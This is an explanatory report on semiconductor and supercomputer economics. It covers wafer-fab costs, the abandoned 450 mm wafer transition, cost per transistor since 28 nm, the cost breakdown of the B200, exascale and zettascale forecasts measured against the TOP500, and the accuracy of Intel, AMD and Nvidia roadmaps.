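The formula also shows why Rock's law did not stop transistors from getting cheaper. Factories cost more, but they processed more silicon and fitted more transistors into each square millimetre. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) gives this explanation. If the cost of processing a given area stays constant and the area of a transistor halves every three years, cost per transistor falls 21% a year. If the area halves every two years, the cost falls almost 30% a year.

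Processing costs rose after about 2002. In figures Intel gave investors in 2015, the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon rose about 7% a year from 2002 to 2012, while the area per transistor fell 21% a year, so the cost per transistor fell about 16% a year. Rising processing costs cancelled roughly a quarter of the saving from smaller transistors. Costs rose partly because manufacturers never made an expected switch to larger wafers.

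### The saving that never came

Many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more chips. The industry introduced 200 mm wafers in 1991 and 300 mm wafers in 2001, and each change lowered the cost of processing a given area. A 450 mm wafer would have had 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers to arrive with the 22 nm generation, which it introduced in 2012. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a pilot line by 2012, and TSMC's announcement cited the ten-year interval between earlier transitions (TSMC, 2008).

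The plan progressed far enough for suppliers to build equipment. G450C (2013), a consortium of five chip makers and New York State, expected suppliers to deliver more than 25 machines for 450 mm wafers that year. *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) reports that by January 2014 the consortium was planning for volume production in 2018 or 2019. Intel pulled back later that year, and the consortium ended its work in 2016. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) quotes Hutcheson as saying that 450 mm was "probably dead for another five to 10 years." Almost ten years later, the largest wafers in production are still 300 mm across.

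The obstacles to larger wafers were mostly commercial. Shang-Yi Chiang, then TSMC's head of research, later said in an oral history that he had advised against the change in 2013. According to SemiWiki, he thought it would occupy too many of TSMC's engineers and help its larger rivals, Intel and Samsung, push it out of the market. Intel had underused factories and an empty factory building in Arizona. Equipment makers had paid for the move to 300 mm wafers and didn't see how they would recover the cost of another move. A 1997 industry study found that a wafer size had to stay in production for about 24 years for everyone to earn back their investment, according to Cadence, a chip-design software company.

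Bauer and colleagues estimated that manufacturers without 450 mm factories would have costs 30% higher than those with them. The saving lost by not building them was therefore about 23%, or roughly one year's decline at the old rate. They also calculated that one or two such factories could supply a whole market segment, such as computer processors. Switching to 450 mm was therefore hard to justify, because most manufacturers could get the saving only by building more capacity than they could sell.

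### Has cost per transistor stopped falling since 28 nm?

Companies that design chips but pay others to make them were the first to complain about manufacturing costs. Flamm reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom said publicly that their cost per transistor was falling more slowly than before or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD kept their graphics chips at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016 and skipped the 20 nm generation. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

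Bauer and colleagues give a reason to expect rising factory costs to slow the fall in the price of computing. They estimated that moving from 32 to 22 nm raised fabrication costs by about 40%, largely because of multiple patterning. If wafer costs rose that much and density doubled, transistors would still get 30% cheaper. With the 1.6-fold increase in density that Chan and colleagues measured, transistors would get only about 12% cheaper.

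Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google told a chip conference in 2023 that it had been flat since 28 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's data show 100 million gates costing slightly more than in 2012. Or-Bach had a reason to exaggerate, since his company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Google buys chips and has no such reason.

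The main evidence against this view came from Intel. Its 2015 figures show cost per transistor falling about 20% a year between the 22 and 14 nm generations, faster than before. Flamm compared them with figures Intel had presented in 2012 and found that the company had changed its numbers for earlier years. In the 2012 figures, costs fell about 30% a year until 2007 and then 18% a year, while in the 2015 figures they fell 12% to 18% a year over the same period and then fell faster. Intel had probably switched from counting transistors on real chips to calculating a theoretical density from its design rules. Its claim that the decline sped up is therefore weak, although both sets of figures show costs still falling at 22 nm.

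Intel and the chip designers could both have been right, because Intel made far more copies of each design. Every design needs its own set of lithography masks. Flamm puts the cost of a set at $450,000 to $700,000 for a 130 nm chip in 2001 and $10–18 million at 14 nm. A $14 million set adds $2,800 per wafer if it is spread over 5,000 wafers, but only $140 if it is spread over 100,000. Processing each wafer costs $6,000 to $10,000. Small customers therefore stopped getting cheaper transistors sooner than Intel did.

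The evidence from finished processor prices is inconclusive. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell almost 50% a year around 2000 but only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that Intel was giving large unpublished discounts on older chips, and that quality-adjusted prices were still falling about 40% a year. Flamm tested this using retail prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010 and found that the relationship between retail and list prices did not change after 2006. This is evidence against the hidden discounts but does not rule them out, because nobody outside Intel knows what large computer makers paid. Intel was also raising its profit margins from about 2010, so prices could have levelled off while costs kept falling.

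More recent evidence suggests that the cost per transistor is rising for AI chips. With 1.55 times the density of 5 nm and the same yields, a 2 nm wafer must cost less than about $26,000 for its transistors to be cheaper than those on the $17,000 wafer in the B200 example. At $30,000 per wafer, a widely reported price in 2025, they would cost 14% more. For a very large AI chip, Bajarin's model shows a much steeper rise, from $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, TSMC's successor to 2 nm, though Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figure. Mask costs cannot explain the increase, because a product like the B200 spreads them over roughly 250,000 wafers a year.

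### Could one factory absorb the world economy?

A comment under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* uses Rock's law to argue against long-range forecasts of cheap computing. World output in 2020 was about $85 trillion, 5,000 times the cost of TSMC's $17 billion factory. Closing that gap takes log₂ 5,000, or 12.3, doublings of factory costs relative to world output. If factory costs double every 4 years and the economy every 25, the ratio of factory costs to output doubles 1/4 − 1/25 = 0.21 times a year. A single factory would therefore cost as much as the world's annual output after about 59 years, in around 2080.

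The date when one factory would cost all the world's output depends heavily on how fast factory costs grow. The commenter also cites an estimate that they grew 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, which moves the date to about 2110. At the pace between Moore's 1995 figure and TSMC's 2020 factory, it would be about 2167. The practical limit would come much sooner. A single factory would cost 1% of world output in 2047 under Rock's law, or in 2087 at the pace between Moore's figure and TSMC's factory.

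In 1995, Moore made a similar calculation for the whole chip industry. Chip sales were 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on trend they would have reached 1% by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and 100% by mid-century. Moore wrote that anything much over 1% would surprise him. Chip sales in 2025 were roughly $800 billion, or about 0.7% of world output.

Another commenter replied that factories have become more productive as well as more expensive, so the cost of each chip has stayed fairly stable. If money ran short, companies could build cheaper factories with lower output. The counterargument is that factories don't scale down well. Suppose the world could afford two factories in one decade and 0.02 in the next, with each later factory a hundred times as productive. Total output would be the same in theory, but nobody can build a fiftieth of a factory. A plant built for a fiftieth of the money would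 produce much less than a fiftieth of the output. For example, an EUV machine with a weaker laser might produce no usable light.

The rejoinder is right about indivisibility, but the commenter also draws a stronger conclusion from it. To keep factories at a constant share of the economy, their cost growth would have to slow to about a sixth of its rate. If progress in computing depended entirely on that growth, a 3.5-year doubling time would become about 20 years. But factory costs have actually doubled every eight years, so the same reasoning gives about 11 years. Part of the progress also comes from better designs that need no larger factory.

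High minimum factory costs have so far reduced the number of manufacturers more than they have slowed progress. In 2012 Intel predicted that by 2016 only Samsung, TSMC and Intel itself would have enough volume to justify leading-edge logic factories. GlobalFoundries competed at the leading edge until 2018, so the prediction was right but two years early. TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment, according to Conversable Economist.

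### What a buyer of AI chips pays for

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one accelerator module, excluding the server. Reported selling prices are $30,000 to $40,000, and the last column uses the midpoint.

| Part of the price | Amount | Share of manufacturing cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
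| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Power supply, board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | – | 82% |

Failed packages waste processor dies as well as memory, so the full cost of the processor silicon is about $1,100. If TSMC doubled its wafer price and Nvidia passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, the B200 would cost only 3% more. Doubling the price of memory would add about 10%. Nvidia's margin on these chips is below 82% because it sells most of them inside servers and racks, which have lower margins. Its company-wide margin is about 73%.

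A change in margin can therefore outweigh several years of manufacturing progress. At a 50% margin, the same B200 would sell for $12,800, and its price-performance would be 2.7 times as high. Forecasts that extrapolate measured GPU price-performance include such changes, intentionally or not. However, a margin can fall that far only once, while increases in wafer cost compound with each generation. Cheaper memory is also uncertain, since Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed nearly all high-bandwidth memory output into 2028.

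## Why did exascale supercomputers come later than the trend implied?

An exascale supercomputer performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers. The trend of the 1990s and 2000s implied that the first one would arrive in about 2018, but none appeared on the public ranking until May 2022. Processors kept improving at roughly their old rate, but laboratories increased the number in each new machine more slowly than before, largely because of the electricity the processors use.

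### The TOP500 and its straight line

The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose operators submit a result. The ranking is based on LINPACK, a test in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the list's editors insisted on measured speeds because people were quoting "outlandish" estimates for machines that barely worked or didn't exist.

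Solving for n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Operators usually choose the largest n that fits in memory. The Chinese machine LineShine, first on the list since June 2026, solved for 37.6 million unknowns, according to Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). That takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at its speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A machine with slow memory can still get a high score because there are about 25 million operations for each number in the problem, so a processor can do a lot of arithmetic on the data it fetches.

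Until 2008, speeds on the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, or a thousandfold in just under 11 years. The record machines followed the same pattern, with ASCI Red passing 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997 and Roadrunner, built by IBM for Los Alamos, passing 10^15 in 2008. At that pace, a machine would reach 10^18 in 2019, and a curve fitted to all the record machines reaches it in 2018. Lucas (2007), in *Exascale Computing Study*, already used "circa 2018" as the date.

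Strohmaier and colleagues split the growth into two parts, using new machines without GPUs or other special processors.

| Annual growth | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 29% | 7% |
| Speed per processor | 45% | 45% |
| The two combined | 87% | 55% |

The combined figures are close to the growth in performance of the 500th-ranked machine on the list, which was 91% a year before 2008 and 55% a year afterwards. At 55% a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 16 years. So the old trend had depended on buying more processors every year as well as better ones.

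The Next Platform (2019) reports that Strohmaier later gave a different explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. The two accounts are compatible, because without that scaling a centre that keeps buying more processors reaches the limits of its building sooner. It then has to build a bigger one, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere, according to TOP500. Many waited, and the average time a machine spent on the list tripled after 2008.

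The largest machines stayed on the old trend for five more years. In 2014 the list's editors said that very large installations up to June 2013 had masked the slowdown lower on the list (quoted in The Register, 2014). Most forecasts of exascale in 2018 were made before the largest machines slowed, but anyone looking at the bottom of the list after 2008 had some warning.

### The 2008 exascale study

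In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA asked Peter Kogge, a computer architect at the University of Notre Dame, whether exascale computing was feasible by 2015. That deadline allowed about half the time the previous thousandfold gain had taken. DARPA also set limits of 20 megawatts of power and 500 server racks (Kogge 2011, *The Tops in Flops*). To run at 10^18 FLOP/s on 20 megawatts, a machine can use only 20 picojoules per operation, which is an efficiency of 50 billion FLOP/s per watt.

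The arithmetic alone took about 70 picojoules per operation at the time, and Kogge's group expected that to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade. But each operation also requires moving almost 200 bits of data in and out of memory, often several times. Including that movement, the group estimated that a conventional design in 2015 would use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation. At that rate, an exascale machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

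The group therefore started a new design from scratch, which it called the "aggressive strawman". William Dally, then at Stanford and later Nvidia's chief scientist, did most of the design. Each processor chip had 742 simple cores and was attached directly to 16 memory chips. The cores ran at only 1.5 GHz and had four arithmetic units each. The full machine needed 583 racks and 166 million cores. It would draw 67 megawatts, or one watt for every 14.9 billion FLOP/s, less than a third of the efficiency DARPA wanted.

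Even this power estimate relied on the generous assumptions that the supply voltage would be 0.5 volts and that programs would seldom need data from outside the chip. The voltage was the best industry projection for 2015, and real processors still haven't reached it. A later study that dropped the assumption about data put the power at about 500 megawatts.

The group concluded that DARPA's machine could not be built by 2015. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* quotes its finding that existing trends were "insufficient" for exascale within five to ten years. That was correct, since no exascale machine existed by 2018, ten years after the report.

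### How Summit and Frontier compared

In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first listed machine to reach 10^18 FLOP/s. In *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, Kogge and Dally (2022) reassessed their old design. They put Frontier seven years behind DARPA's goal and four years behind the extrapolated curve, whose slope they say changed in 2013.

| Machine | Speed (10^18 FLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
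|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's goal for 2015 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Aggressive design of 2008 | 1 | 67 | 14.9 |
| Summit, 2018 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 1.1 | 21 | 52.2 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.2 | 42 | 52.1 |

Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, almost exactly matched the efficiency of the 2008 design. A machine 6.7 times its size would have reached about 10^18 FLOP/s on about 67 megawatts, in the year the trend implied. Summit cost roughly $200 million, so the larger machine might have cost $1.3 billion. A laboratory willing to pay several times the usual price could have kept to the trend, so the four-year delay was partly a decision about money and power.

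Waiting four years made the machine much cheaper to run, because Frontier used about a third of the power an enlarged Summit would have. Frontier met DARPA's efficiency target, though it slightly exceeded 20 megawatts. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper, lists the constraints at the time as under $200 million, under 20 megawatts and delivery in 2018. Frontier cost about $600 million, so it missed that price-performance target by a factor of about 2.7, and it arrived four years late.

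### What the study got right and wrong

Kogge and Dally credit the study with predicting that exascale machines would still use CMOS, that clock speeds would stay flat, and that processors would have many simple cores on chips near the largest size a scanner can print. It also correctly predicted that memory would sit in stacks close to the processor, that moving data would take more energy than arithmetic, and that signalling between chips would get faster. Its network layout, in which switches with many ports keep any two nodes a few hops apart, is essentially the one Frontier uses.

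Most importantly, the study left out the mixture of CPUs and GPUs. Its aggressive design was uniform, with only four arithmetic units per core, whereas one instruction in a GPU drives many more. The design therefore needed about 224,000 nodes, each with its own network connections, and the switching used a great deal of power. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes with four GPUs each. Its memory stacks also have more and slower connections than the study expected.

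Wide GPUs also made the parallelism manageable. An exascale program may have to keep a billion operations going at once, and in 2009 the largest application on record managed about 100,000, according to OLCF's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). The study correctly predicted the need for a billion simultaneous operations but did not foresee the programming methods that let people use that much parallelism.

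The study also missed low-precision arithmetic for machine learning. It assumed 64-bit numbers throughout, but GPU makers were soon adding units for 16-bit ones. A newer test, HPL-MxP, solves the equations mostly in low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Frontier scores 11.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s on it, more than eight times its current LINPACK score.

The study's other wrong predictions were too pessimistic. It didn't anticipate that anyone would cool 500-watt chips, and it warned that a machine with millions of parts might fail constantly. Kogge and Dally say reliability proved "not a show-stopper", but it came close to being one. In ORNL's *The Journey to Frontier*, the project's chief technical officer recalls that six months before the record run his team "couldn't keep it running". A year before the run, the vendor had said it couldn't get some critical parts.

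### Did Frontier really meet the goal?

DARPA wanted a thousand times the capability of a 2008 machine, including memory, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. Frontier achieved this for arithmetic, with over a thousand times as many FLOP/s per cabinet as Roadrunner and more than a hundred times as many per watt. But Kogge and Dally call the improvement in memory and bandwidth "miserable". Since 2008, the leading machines' memory capacity has fallen more than tenfold relative to their speed, and their memory bandwidth more than threefold.

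The study predicted this. Its own design had only 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes per FLOP/s, while supercomputer designers would like one byte per FLOP/s. Frontier has about three times as much memory as the study's design.

Supercomputers score much lower on HPCG, a test that depends more than LINPACK on fetching data from memory. Both tests solve linear equations, but in HPCG most of the entries are zero, as in many simulations of physical systems, so the processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. Kogge and Dally estimate that HPCG needs 8 to 10 bytes from memory per operation. LineShine leads this ranking as well, with 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s (TOP500 (2026)), which is about 2% of exascale and 1% of its LINPACK score. Japan's Fugaku, from 2020, scores 16 × 10^15. Since Fugaku, the best LINPACK score has risen fivefold, but the best HPCG score has risen by less than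 40%.

### Scoring the forecasts

Some forecasters rejected straight-line extrapolation early. In his slides *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) estimated that exascale machines evolved from existing designs would arrive "at best 2020ish". In 2011 he wrote that success would take a coordinated effort of a decade or more. Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500 list, called straight-line extrapolation "wrong" in the list's May 2013 interview *No Exascale for You!*. He had bet the head of Germany's Jülich supercomputing centre $2,000 that no machine on the list would reach 10^18 FLOP/s by November 2019. By 2015 some people had become too pessimistic, and Conover reported that exascale machines could be "as few as ten years away".

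| Forecast made | Forecaster | First exascale machine | Slip against 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | DARPA (goal) | 2015 | 7 |
| 2007 | Lucas | About 2018 | 4 |
| 2009 | Kogge, for evolved designs | About 2020 at best | At most 2 |
| 2010 | *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* | 2018 | 4 |
| 2011 | Kogge | 2021 or later | At most 1 |
| 2013 | Simon | After November 2019 | Correct |
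| 2015 | Conover | 2025 at the earliest | −3 or less |

Simon won his bet, but not all of his reasons proved correct. He thought the recent gains in efficiency were a one-time benefit of switching to accelerators and simpler cores, and said there was "no more magic". Efficiency then rose enough for an exascale machine to run on about 20 megawatts. He also expected a LINPACK run at exascale to take five or six days, not a few hours.

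The slips would be smaller if China's unlisted machines counted. The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022) reports that OceanLight, in Wuxi, was rumoured to have reached 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK, and that Tianhe-3, in Tianjin, was also said to exceed 10^18. Reports in late 2021 dated the OceanLight run to March of that year, about 14 months before Frontier's. Counting that run would cut the slip to about six years against DARPA's goal and three against the curve.

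Neither centre submitted a result, so outsiders can't check these figures, but they are plausible given what China has since listed. The right date for judging forecasts of when an exascale machine would appear on the TOP500 is 2022. If the forecast was about when somebody could build one, 2021 is probably better, though that is still later than the trend implied.

### The list in November 2026

Five machines on the November 2026 list reach at least 10^18 FLOP/s. LineShine is the fastest at 2.198 × 10^18, followed by El Capitan (1.809), Frontier (1.353) and Aurora (1.012) in the United States and JUPITER (1.000) in Germany. The top ten haven't changed since June, and only 27 of the 500 machines are new, the fewest ever.

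Growth has slowed further since 2022. The top speed doubled in about four years between Frontier's first result and LineShine's, compared with every 13 months on the trend before 2008. The speed of the machine in 500th place rose from 716 × 10^12 FLOP/s in June 2018 (TOP500, 2018) to 2,857 × 10^12 in November 2026 (ServerNews, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю*, 2026). At that rate, 18% a year, a thousandfold gain takes 42 years.

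LineShine is also no more efficient than Frontier was four years earlier, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because LineShine uses domestically designed processors and China has limited access to the best manufacturing. El Capitan, which has newer AMD chips, gets about 60 billion FLOP/s per watt, only about 15% more than Frontier. By comparison, efficiency rose 3.5-fold in the four years between Summit and Frontier.

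### Forecasts of 10^21 FLOP/s

The next thousandfold step is zettascale, or 10^21 FLOP/s. In October 2021 Intel said it aimed to reach it by 2027. Raja Koduri, who ran its graphics business, split the gain into factors of 16 from architecture, 5 from manufacturing, 3 from moving data more efficiently and 2 from power and cooling. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 480, which would take Aurora, then expected to reach 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, to almost 10^21.

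The forecast has a year left, but it is certain to miss on LINPACK, because LineShine would have to become 455 times as fast to meet it. If the speed of the top machine keeps growing at its average rate since 2018, it will reach the target in about 2043. At the slower rate since Frontier, it will do so in about 2062. Aurora, the starting point for Intel's plan, has also reached only half the speed that Koduri assumed. In early 2025 Intel cancelled the commercial release of Falcon Shores, the chip meant for the middle stage of the plan.

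Chinese supercomputer designers at the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious, forecasting in 2018 that a zettascale machine drawing 100 megawatts would arrive by 2035. Such a machine would need to deliver 10 trillion FLOP/s per watt, about 190 times LineShine's efficiency, within the next nine years.

Kogge and Dally argue that a zettascale LINPACK machine isn't feasible at any reasonable power. A 64-bit arithmetic unit used about 10 picojoules per operation in 2022, and they expect that to fall to 2 or 3. At 10^21 operations a second, arithmetic would then draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, not counting data movement. Frontier used about 19 picojoules per operation in total, roughly half of it for arithmetic. With the same split, a zettascale machine would draw 4 to 6 gigawatts.

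They expect little help from manufacturing. Gates may get three times shorter, but metal pitch is unlikely to improve much. Stacking circuits might give eight times the density, but at high cost and with little energy saved. They would rather use specialised hardware to aim for a thousandfold gain on particular applications by about 2036, and cite a bioinformatics accelerator that achieved a 15,000-fold gain.

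The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable". AI companies are now building data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, so a power draw of a few gigawatts is no longer absurd. But those companies have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, and the laboratories that need it can't afford data centres that large.

The number format also explains how Oracle could announce a "zettascale" cluster in 2024. The cluster offered up to 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell chips with a peak of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes operations that the chips skip because one of the inputs is zero. At 64 bits, the same chips peak at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 500 times less.

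### Why AI clusters outgrew the list

In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each can do 67 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, so together they peak at 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even at half that speed, the cluster would rank first on today's TOP500 list, whose 500 machines together reach only 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

AI companies have little reason to submit LINPACK results. A run occupies the whole machine for hours, competitors can infer the machine's size from the result, and the benchmark measures 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. Chip makers know this, and Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has about a thirtieth of the 64-bit speed of its predecessor, the B200. The newest AI clusters would therefore score poorly on LINPACK regardless of their size.

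They also have far more money than the laboratories. The Russian magazine Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 (*Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026). Shilov links the record-low number of new entries to AI data centres buying up the hardware (*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). LineShine's first place is likewise a poor measure of AI capability. On the mixed-precision test it came fourth in June, with 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, *June 2026*, 2026), less than half of El Capitan's 16.7 × 10^18.

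The list's slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how much computing is available for AI. It reflects what public laboratories can afford to buy and power. AI companies have returned to adding many more processors every year, which drove the list's growth before 2008.

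## How reliable are chip makers' own roadmaps?

The companies building AI data centres plan around the roadmaps of a few suppliers, above all Nvidia. These roadmaps cover only the next one to four years. Most of their recent dates have been accurate to within about a year, but their specifications have been less reliable. Few roadmaps can be scored on price, because chip makers rarely announce prices in advance.

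### Intel's 10 nm process and five nodes in four years

The worst recent miss by a major chip maker was Intel's 10 nm process. In 2012 Intel planned to introduce it in 2015. In July 2015 Intel moved the date to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 to 2019. In 2018 it sold small numbers of one low-end 10 nm laptop processor with the built-in graphics switched off. Intel first sold 10 nm chips in quantity in the autumn of 2019, four years late, and server versions followed in 2021. It had tried to increase transistor density 2.7-fold in one generation instead of the usual twofold, using multiple patterning for the finest lines, and for years too few of the chips worked.

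In July 2021 Intel's new chief executive, Patrick Gelsinger, promised five process nodes in four years.

| Process | Plan of July 2021 | First product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Products in 2021 | November 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Products in 2023 | December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Ready to manufacture in late 2023 | June 2024 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | None: Intel dropped it in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | January 2026 |

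Intel measured itself by when each process was ready for manufacturing, which can be a year before anyone can buy a chip. Counting by products instead, Intel delivered four nodes in four and a half years. The plan's node count was also generous, because Intel 7 was a new name for an improved 10 nm process that was almost finished, and Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4. Even so, the plan went far better than 10 nm had. In 2022 Intel moved the date for 18A forward to late 2024, so it eventually missed by more than it would have under the original plan.

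### AMD's thirtyfold efficiency goal

In September 2021 AMD set a goal that is easier to check because it had a number, a baseline and a deadline. AMD aimed to make servers with its processors and accelerators 30 times as energy-efficient in AI training and scientific computing between 2020 and 2025. The baseline was a server with four MI50 accelerators. In June 2025 AMD announced that a server with four of its new MI355X chips had reached 38 times the baseline's efficiency.

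The result depends heavily on the number format. At 16 bits, the MI355X has a peak speed about 95 times that of the MI50 and uses 4.7 times the power, so it does about 20 times as much per watt. At 64 bits, the gain per watt is about 2.5 times. Getting near 38 requires comparing 8-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 16-bit arithmetic on the old one, which gives about 40. AMD's definition allowed this comparison because it referred to "lower precision" formats for AI training without specifying one.

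The choice of baseline also helped AMD meet its goal. The baseline chip, the MI50, dates from 2018, and in November 2020 AMD launched the MI100, which was seven times as fast at 16 bits on the same power. Measured from the MI100, 16-bit performance per watt would have risen about threefold. AMD met its published goal, but a forecaster who took that goal to mean that the same calculation would need a thirtieth of the energy would have been badly wrong.

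### Nvidia from Volta to Rubin

Nvidia names each generation of GPUs after a scientist. The table compares its public dates with the start of volume shipments.

| Generation | Promise made | Promised for | Volume shipments | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 2013 | 2016 | Third quarter of 2017 | About 1 year |
| Volta (V100) | 2015 | 2018 | Third quarter of 2017 | About 1 year early |
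| Ampere (A100) | At launch, 2020 | Immediately | May 2020 | None |
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | Third quarter of 2022 | October 2022 | Weeks |
| Blackwell (B200) | May 2024 | August to October 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | About 3 months |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | None |
| Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | August 2026 | None |

Volta has two rows because in 2014 Nvidia inserted another generation, Pascal, before it. The A100 hardly counts as a forecast, since it was already shipping when Nvidia announced it. Nvidia's April 2021 roadmap is a better test. In it, Nvidia promised new data-centre GPUs in 2022 and 2024 without naming them, and Hopper and Blackwell arrived in those years.

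Blackwell was late because of a manufacturing problem. Small silicon bridges join the B200's two dies inside the package. Analysts reported that the package's materials expanded by different amounts when heated, which bent the package and broke connections. In August 2024 Nvidia said that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve the yield, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later accepted full blame for the flaw. Server makers didn't produce large numbers of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a complete rack with 72 Blackwell packages and their liquid cooling, until well into 2025.

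*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies got Rubin's racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell's had taken. Rubin reuses Blackwell's rack design, which probably helped.

Nvidia's own announcements are a poor guide to when Rubin's production started. In October 2025 Huang expected mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. In January 2026 Nvidia said Rubin was in "full production", but partners would have nothing to sell until the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the first samples went to customers in February, a month after that announcement. On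 31 May Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production".

*Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) dates Rubin's first volume shipments to August. Revenue supports a date around then, and it is less open to interpretation than the word "production". Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

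### Rubin's memory bandwidth

Rubin's date did not change, but its specification rose twice and then fell. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read its memory, changed the most. A chatbot produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU must read a large part of the model's parameters. Bandwidth therefore often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

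Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and each stack has 2,048 data connections. Total bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, so every revision of the bandwidth implies a different speed for the memory chips.

| Announced or reported | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Implied speed per connection (billion bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.4 |
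| Late 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 |

The first figure was conservative, since the HBM4 standard allows 8 billion bits per second. Nvidia seems to have made the increases in response to competition. Tom's Hardware, citing an unofficial source, reported that Nvidia also raised the chip's power limit by about 500 watts, to 2,300, to stay clearly ahead of AMD's MI455X. AMD had announced 19.6 TB/s for that family of chips.

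Nvidia's own pages confirm the cut in memory bandwidth. Wccftech reproduces the earlier table, which lists 22 TB/s for one GPU and 1,580 TB/s for a rack of 72. Nvidia's current table lists 19.2 and 1,400 TB/s. The bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs, fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports a larger cut in memory bandwidth for the eight-GPU server, from 176 to 130 TB/s, or 26%. The new figure is about 16 TB/s per GPU, which is what memory running at the standard speed would provide. Network bandwidth rose by 12.5%.

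An Nvidia representative said the earlier figures were "preliminary architectural targets" and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio. Nvidia added that independent benchmarks had used the final specifications all along, so their results stand. The explanation is reasonable for March 2025 but less convincing for January 2026, when Nvidia published 22 TB/s for a product it said was in full production. In February, Tom's Hardware wrongly took the shipment of samples as near-certain evidence that the specifications were frozen.

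Rubin has almost 50% more bandwidth than Nvidia first promised in March 2025 (a forecast-to-outcome ratio of 0.68), but less than Nvidia specified in January 2026 (a ratio of 1.15). The later forecast was closer, but it was too high, which hurts buyers because they may have sized their data centres by it.

### Rubin Ultra, Kyber and Feynman

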